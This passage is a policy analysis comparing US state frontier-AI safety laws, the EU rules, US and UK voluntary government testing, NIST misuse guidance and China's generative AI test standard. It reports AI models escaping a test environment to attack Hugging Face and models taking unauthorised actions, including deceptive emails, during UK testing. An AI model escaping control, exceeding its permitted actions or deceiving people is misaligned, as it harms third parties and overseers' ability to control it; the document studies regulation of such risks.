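All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as foundation models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to these developers.

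The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
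- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary, gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the amended act sets it at 50, as the other two states do.

This definition is narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. If a model stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in unconnected attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. Large-scale manipulation of voters is not on the list. The states' definition is broader in one respect, however. It excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss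 a danger because older models already give the same help, which one reading of the EU definition might allow.

### How the laws differ

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large developer must write, follow and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of a model. The developer must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

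By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain what kind of information it removed. In AGORA's copy of the law, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it in court. A violation can be a missing document, an unreported incident, a materially false or misleading statement, or a failure to follow the company's own framework.

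Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the law sets no fine for a smaller company that ignores these duties.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text scaled back the legislature's requirements after pressure from the technology industry. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million, and $3 million for each later one, down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026).

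The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's duties but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and demand further reporting or publication. Large developers must file with this office a statement of their ownership and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The filing does not depend on the quality of the company's safeguards, so it works as a register rather than a licence. The act has no whistleblower section.

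The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws. Large developers must register from January 2027 and, from 1 January 2028, publish a framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

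The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois protects whistleblowers much as California does. Levi and colleagues give the maximum penalties in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois and New York require companies to report incidents much sooner than California does.

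### Whether the laws require companies to reduce risk

None of the three laws separately requires a company to reduce catastrophic risk to a particular level. They require it to publish a plan for reducing that risk and to follow the plan. Each law defines this plan, or framework, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a plan with no safeguards would probably not qualify. But the company decides how dangerous a model must be before the safeguards apply, and how strong they need to be. The legislatures of California and New York say in their findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the findings create no duty.

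The laws therefore require more than disclosure alone. Unlike the Massachusetts planning law for toxic chemicals, they make companies publish their plans and carry them out. If a company promises to withhold a model that fails a certain test, a state can enforce that promise, but the laws do not require companies to make it.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California |
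| Duty to mitigate | Yes, under Article 55 | None beyond following the company's own framework | As in California | As in California, from 2028 |
| Publication | Under the Code, full documents go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries only where necessary | Framework, and a transparency report at each release | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California, with machine-readable summaries; framework from 2028 |
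| Audit | No annual compliance audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | None | None | Annual and independent, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Alder is a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue and a model large enough to be covered by all four laws. In its framework, Alder commits to testing each model for biological risk with a public set of exam questions. If a model answers more than 95% of them correctly, a senior manager will "consider whether further safeguards are appropriate". The new model scores 97%. The manager spends an afternoon reviewing the result, decides that ordinary refusal training is enough and approves the release. Alder publishes an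 accurate account of all this, and its framework covers the other required subjects in a similar way.

In California, the attorney general could argue that a promise to consider safeguards is not a protocol for mitigating risk. A judge might agree, but SB 53 sets no quality standard that would settle the question. If the framework passes, Alder has complied with the law, because it published its plan, followed it and told the truth. SB 53 gives the state no power to fine the company for setting a poor threshold or to take the model off the market.

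The attorney general could still use older laws, which SB 53 leaves in force. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. A similar suit against Alder would be harder to bring before its model had caused any trouble, and a deception claim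 would be harder still because Alder had been open about its methods.

New York's attorney general could make a slightly stronger case that Alder's framework lacked the required detail. The new office could also order Alder to publish more, such as the manager's reasons. Its rulemaking power does not clearly let it require a better test or a stronger safeguard, because the act contains no such duty for the rules to implement.

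In Illinois, an auditor would compare Alder's conduct with its framework and would probably find substantial compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, so the published report might reveal how few controls could have stopped a release after a worrying score. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether 95% was a sensible threshold. The audit could even help Alder, since customers may read a clean report as evidence that the model is safe.

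The EU could challenge the decision itself. Article 55 requires Alder to assess and mitigate systemic risk, regardless of what is in its framework. If Alder had signed the Code, officials could argue that a public question set was not a state-of-the-art evaluation. If it had not, Alder would have to show that its own method was adequate. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request documents, evaluate the model, demand mitigation where it finds a serious systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It could fine a company of Alder's size up to $300 million. Officials might not succeed, because they would still have to argue about what "appropriate" mitigation means, but they would have a legal basis for the argument.

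The state laws allow better public scrutiny than the EU's rules. Any biologist in California could read Alder's framework and explain within days why the test was too easy. In the EU, the framework might reach only the AI Office, so outsiders might not learn of the problem unless officials acted.

### Whether disclosure rewards vague promises

Alder's case leads to the main objection to these laws, which is that they put more careful companies at greater legal risk. A company can be penalised for breaking a specific promise, but a vague one is almost impossible to break. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if it helps beginners complete a set laboratory task, while a rival promises to take "reasonable steps". The attorney general can check compliance only with the first promise.

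Companies can also withdraw promises. SB 53 requires them to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but not to give advance notice or get the state's consent. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and it did not require the company to keep that pledge.

Defenders of disclosure reply that promises used to have no legal force. The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 were voluntary, and Wiener had complained that the industry's promises in general were too. Now a company can be penalised for publishing a specific safeguard and quietly omitting it, or for misleading the public about its compliance. The leading developers had also published fairly specific frameworks before the laws existed, so they cannot make them vaguer without publishing the weaker version and explaining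 the change, which customers, journalists and legislators can then judge for themselves.

This reply works well for outright dishonesty and for promises that companies have already made, but less well for future promises, because the threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. Concern for their reputation may push them to promise more, but nobody can assume it will when a rival is about to release a better model.

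The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company like Alder, although several violations would cost more. A fine of that size might not deter a company from breaking its framework if delaying a release would cost far more. It is perhaps also too small to make companies rewrite their frameworks out of fear, so the small penalties weaken both the objection and the reply.

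Officials must also discover that a company has broken a promise before they can enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that enforcement will depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits address this directly, but they make vagueness matter more. An auditor can check whether a company ran a named test before release, but has little to check if the framework promises only "reasonable steps". New York may have the simplest remedy, because its office could use its rulemaking power to require measurable thresholds in every published framework, though companies would still choose what those thresholds are.

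Disclosure may be starting to lead to more specific duties, as its supporters intended. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. It also wants stronger protection against models that get round a developer's internal controls. SB 53 has a gap here, because it lets each company decide how closely to monitor its models. An attack that injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion of damage might not count as a critical safety incident unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

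## The case for voluntary commitments and government testing

The Trump administration opposes the kind of law that California, New York and Illinois have passed. It would rather have companies promise to control their models and let government specialists test them. The United Kingdom also relies on testing by agreement. Supporters of this approach argue that binding rules would slow development, burden smaller firms and write immature methods into law. They also argue that expert testers can find dangerous flaws without a statute.

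### Why supporters prefer agreement to law

The administration worries most about losing time to China. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). If he is right, even a short delay could hurt the United States, and a law that slowed only American companies would help their rivals.

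The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay would be. The EU's Code and the three state laws all let a company release a model without waiting for official approval, and a careful company would do much of the required testing anyway. A rule that blocked every release until the model passed a fixed test could cause a much longer delay, especially if the test was poor.

Supporters have good evidence that the tests are immature. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the available methods as "still nascent". NIST warns that a cheap test may suggest a danger that a more realistic one does not confirm, and that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real conditions. The trade association SIIA had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical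 guidance on carrying them out.

Government testers may also know things that companies do not. NIST points out that officials and specialists closely guard some information about chemical and biological weapons, so a developer may be unable to judge whether its model's answers would help an attacker. This is a strong reason for government to test models, but a weaker one for making the tests voluntary, because the same experts could run them if the law required testing.

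### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs most of this work. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined in May 2026.

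The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

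A company may be more willing to hand over such a version if the tester cannot fine it. But CAISI also cannot demand a model, delay its release or order a fix. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", but it did not say in its announcement how many evaluations had found a serious problem or changed a company's plans. The 40 evaluations therefore show that companies cooperate, but not how much safer their models have become.

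On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order to formalise pre-release testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials had to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" that the developer and government would choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers this consistent with the administration's policy of avoiding "overly burdensome regulation".

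Leading companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House in early August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude models whose parameters anyone can download and run (open-weight models), including the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most.

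There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. The case for hiding which models qualify or what a company agrees to do seems weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out a legal licensing requirement, but a company that depends on government contracts may feel it has little choice but to take part.

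The timing of the review is another weakness. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, but a review at that stage would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing and which involved an unreleased model. The framework does partly address internal use, because the company's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review.

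### The White House Accord

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at other companies led to calls for stronger controls. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement of what companies should do. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

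The accord contains four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. Its controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them too.
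4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. IANS quotes a passage that allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. A company's obligations therefore depend on which agreements it has accepted. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI, whereas Meta signed the accord but was not among the five companies in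 CAISI's announcements.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers establishes how safe a model must be.

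The accord's outside auditor and board committee would be real additions to a company's own testing, and neither California nor New York requires them. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but didn't might also face a claim for deceptive business practices under older laws. But a company could openly withdraw, and the accord would give nobody a right to stop it.

### Federal pressure on the states

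The administration supports voluntary measures and is also trying to remove state laws. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. This normally comes from a statute passed by Congress, and Congress has not passed one on AI safety.

Trump has tried to reach a similar result through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. It required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund left for purposes other than building networks.

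Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order leaves those laws in place but makes them more expensive to pass and defend, which can be enough to influence a legislature. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Republican had written the bill, and it had passed a House committee without dissent.

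The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado replaced that act with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure has not stopped the states altogether, since Illinois passed its frontier AI law despite the administration's opposition.

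### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a proposal to preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze.

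The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would apply to developers above the same training threshold as the state laws, and it would stop states from imposing new duties on them in the main areas those laws cover: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. In exchange, developers would have federal duties in the same areas. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

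Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also add audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

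Three other members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act on the same day. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It too would let states go further. The members are still collecting comments on the text.

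The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and ongoing safety assessments. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process closer to government testing, in which NIST would lead the work of testing and verifying models. Congress has enacted none of these plans. Trump could veto them, and the Democrats' majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Any law will probably need substantial Republican support.

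A federal floor would not give companies the single rulebook they want, since each state could still add to it. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December debate that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". Harmonisation is a reason to pass one federal law, but it does not show that the law should be weak or that voluntary promises would suffice. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Butler made a similar point in the same debate, saying that Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

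### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk* is the closest American text to a standard for preventing misuse. It is voluntary guidance, also known as AI 800-1, and it sets seven objectives:

1. **Identify the risk.** Before training, the developer predicts the model's abilities by studying similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles". One might describe a criminal group that wants to shut down a hospital, the chain of tasks it would have to complete, and which of those tasks the model would make easier. The developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, counting only the risk that the model adds to existing tools.
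2. **Plan.** The developer matches each expected ability to suitable safeguards and decides what it will do if they prove inadequate.
3. **Prevent theft.** If a stolen copy would be dangerous, the developer should build the model only once its security is good enough, and should adjust or halt the work if the threat grows.
4. **Measure.** Cheap automated tests come first, followed by costlier ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers draw out the model's best performance, and a "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get round the safeguards.
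5. **Mitigate before release.** The developer needs evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. If the remaining risk is too high, it should change or delay the release.
6. **Monitor and respond.** After release, the developer looks for misuse, prepares for incidents and rewards people who report flaws. It should also promise not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith.
7. **Disclose.** The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares verified cases of misuse.

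The fourth step includes a rule for experiments. A red team cannot attack a real hospital, so it attempts a harmless substitute, which NIST says should be at least as easy as the real attack, including any difficulty the safeguards add. If a well-equipped team fails at this easier task, a similar attacker would probably fail at the real one, whereas failure at a harder substitute would prove very little.

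NIST also suggests a margin of safety at the fifth step, because attackers keep learning after the tests end. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain, but NIST gives no figure.

The sequence resembles the Code's, but the scope differs. NIST covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. It includes sexual images of children and fake intimate images of real people, which are not among the Code's four specified risks. Its practices are examples that a developer may replace, and the acceptable level of risk is whatever the developer can tolerate within the law. NIST also lists an increase in expected benefits among the reasons for revising the safeguards.

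NIST's caution about its own methods supports the case against writing particular tests into law. But the guidance, like the Code, shows that a text can describe a fairly demanding process without specifying the tests. The immaturity of testing is therefore a better argument against a fixed pass mark than against binding duties in general.

NIST invited comments on the second draft of its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* lists the consultation as closed, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The draft relied partly on an executive order by President Joe Biden, which Donald Trump revoked within days of the draft's publication.

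### The United Kingdom's model

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with their developers' consent, which can give it considerable access. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with live internet access and important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The institute disclosed these actions and began building stronger controls for its tests.

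The episode supports the claim that government experts can find serious problems without a statute, though it also shows that their tests can be hazardous. The institute has no statutory power to make a company hand over a model, answer questions about its training, postpone a release or fix a flaw. A developer that refused would lose the institute's advice and probably some goodwill, but would not break the law. The system is therefore weakest when a company expects a bad result or is in a hurry.

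In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update on AI a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier models. The committee's proposal goes well beyond testing, and a comprehensive bill would take time to agree. Parliament could instead pass a short act that gave the institute a right of access to the most capable models but did not prescribe particular tests. That would remove the main weakness of the present system, although companies might then share less than they do now.

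### Costs and smaller firms

Compliance can take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue because some of the costs are roughly fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and reports whatever its size. If these cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, but a company with $500 million would spend 1%. Schruers argues that conflicting state rules add to this burden and could lead some services to leave certain states.

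Measured evidence on frontier AI rules is hard to find, partly because the rules are new. A useful study would need to establish how many hours companies spend on compliance, how long compliance delays their releases, and how much of the work they would have done anyway.

A much larger estimate comes from the tech trade group CCIA, whose chief economist calculated in November 2025 that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance, and it covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

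The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. That count overstates the patchwork for frontier developers, who face three state laws with the same definitions and many of the same duties. Schruers's example of a conflict came from online safety, where some laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so.

The rules on systemic risk also cover very few companies. In the EU they apply to perhaps 5 to 15 providers, and most of the state duties apply only to developers above the $500 million revenue threshold. None of these duties apply to a start-up that builds a legal assistant on somebody else's model, or to most firms that train their own small models. The White House nevertheless opposed Utah's bill, which placed its heaviest duties on companies above the same revenue threshold.

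A young company with little revenue but enough investment to train a very large model has the strongest case for an exception. The states would exempt it from most of the duties they impose, but the EU has no revenue test and could require it to do much the same work as Google. Regulators could reduce that burden by accepting simpler documents from smaller providers, although a developer's small size does not make its model less dangerous.

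Voluntary systems can also disadvantage smaller firms. Nolan found that smaller and open-source developers feared the unpublished federal framework would push customers towards "government-approved" models from the largest companies. Some did not know whether they could submit a model. Under a published law, they would at least know whether it applied to them and what they had to do.

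## The case for tests set by government: China, compared with South Korea and Japan

China has published a pass mark, which none of the laws described so far includes. Its government lists the kinds of answer it considers unsafe, specifies how to test for them, and requires companies to file a service with the regulator before offering it to the public.

### Why a government might write the test

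The main attraction of tests set by government is that a company can't choose its own limit, whereas the hypothetical Alder probably could in California. A common test makes results easier to compare, and it applies before release, when officials can still prevent harm. Officials can also count failures instead of arguing about whether a safeguard was "appropriate".

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard that contains the pass mark, argues more simply in its introduction that generative AI has created many new risks and that it is therefore "urgently necessary to establish safety baselines".

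A pass mark is a performance standard, and China makes the result measurable by scoring what a model writes.

### Filing before release

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover safety, data protection and generated content, and they require providers to respect "core socialist values", according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo an assessment and file with the regulator, so this duty depends on a service's possible influence on the public rather than the capability of the underlying model.

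By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which ran on models that somebody else had already filed, needed only local registration. The number of filed services was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color cautions that these are not counts of models or companies. The figures also leave out unsuccessful filings, so they are weak evidence of how strict the regulator is.

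The procedure is called a filing but works much like a licence. Apple needed approval to offer its AI features on iPhones in China. It received this in July 2026 and registered the features for tablets and laptops in November. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) adds that the company trained a language model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support. The wait may be fairly short, since Beijing officials put the city's average at two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

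Officials also act after products are released. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. There were several times as many offending products as filed and registered services, so many of the products had probably never gone through the procedure.

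### The numbers in the standard

The test first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260's members drafted the text with universities and companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document provided the standard for the security assessment in the interim rules. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, was developed from it and took effect on 1 November 2025.

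Both versions list 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

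Each company, not the government, writes the questions. It builds its own question banks, which must meet minimum sizes, and draws random samples from them. The figures below come from the State Administration for Market Regulation, and the last column is derived from them.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks | 100 |
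| Safety of answers, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The content bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. Companies should update all the banks at least monthly. The last test in the table is a sensible addition, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. It covers harmless questions about Chinese history, culture and the political system, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

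The standard also covers training data. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the data, at least 96% must be acceptable.

These numbers differ in legal force. The 90% rule is in the main text, but the bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The State Administration for Market Regulation classes the whole standard as "recommended", but it is meant to support filing, so a company that wants to launch a service has a strong reason to follow it. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

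### One assessment worked through

Suppose a company has written 2,000 questions and draws 1,000 at random to test its model. Its staff read the answers and mark each one that contains any of the 31 risks. The model passes if they mark no more than 100, which is a pass rate of at least 90%. Software scores a second sample of 1,000, with the same limit.

The company then asks the model 300 questions that it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 285. When asked 300 harmless questions, it can refuse no more than 15. The model has to pass every part of the test.

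Within each part, though, a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass because it does well on others. If the bank contains 50 questions on incitement to separatism, about 25 will be in the sample. The model could answer all 25 badly and still be allowed 75 more failures. The refusal test has the same weakness. A risk with the minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 500 would supply about 12 of the 300 sampled, so a model could pass even if it answered all of them instead of refusing.

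Whether a model passes also depends partly on chance. A model that would fail on exactly 10% of the whole bank has roughly an even chance of passing on any one sample. The standard does not limit how often a company may draw a new sample after failing.

The 2024 document from TC260 also let a company run the assessment itself if its legal representative and the people in charge of the overall assessment and of its legal part signed the report. The report could conclude that the company had only "partially met" the requirements, as long as it explained the shortfall, so the pass mark was less absolute than it looks, at least on paper.

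The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it does not require the company to keep those questions separate from the ones in the final assessment. A company could therefore train its model on the assessment questions, and a high score would mainly show that the model had learned them.

### What a pass leaves out

A reader can usually tell whether an answer contains an ethnic slur or praises a terrorist group, and software can catch some of these answers with the list of at least 10,000 keywords that the standard recommends. But it takes specialists to judge whether advice on why a bacterial culture stopped growing is harmful, because the words may look innocent and the harm depends on who is asking, what they already know and whether the advice works.

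The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons or cyberattacks. A company could put questions about them under terrorism, national security or the broad category of other illegal content, but the standard does not require it to. The standard does require protection against attacks on the model itself, such as malicious inputs and hidden backdoors, but that does not establish whether the model can help somebody attack a hospital.

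The omission is odd because the drafters had thought about these dangers. In 2024 TC260 told companies to pay attention to AI that might write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself. This advice had no test questions or pass mark, and the 2025 standard leaves it out.

Even a bank of weapons questions would not fix the problem if officials kept the same pass marks. A failure rate of one answer in ten may be tolerable for rude remarks, but it is far too high when a single answer could explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. A 95% refusal rate would also be too low. If an attacker could reword a request and had an independent 5% chance of success each time, they would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts.

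The choice of risks also reflects who made it. Human Rights in China, a campaign group, argues that AI systems in the country are increasingly designed to meet political requirements (HRIC, 2026). A government that chooses the hazards can count criticism of itself as one, and China's list puts incitement to overthrow the socialist system first. This isn't an argument against every government test, since a parliament could choose a different list, but an exact score can make a political choice look like a technical finding.

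### Severe risks in China's safety frameworks

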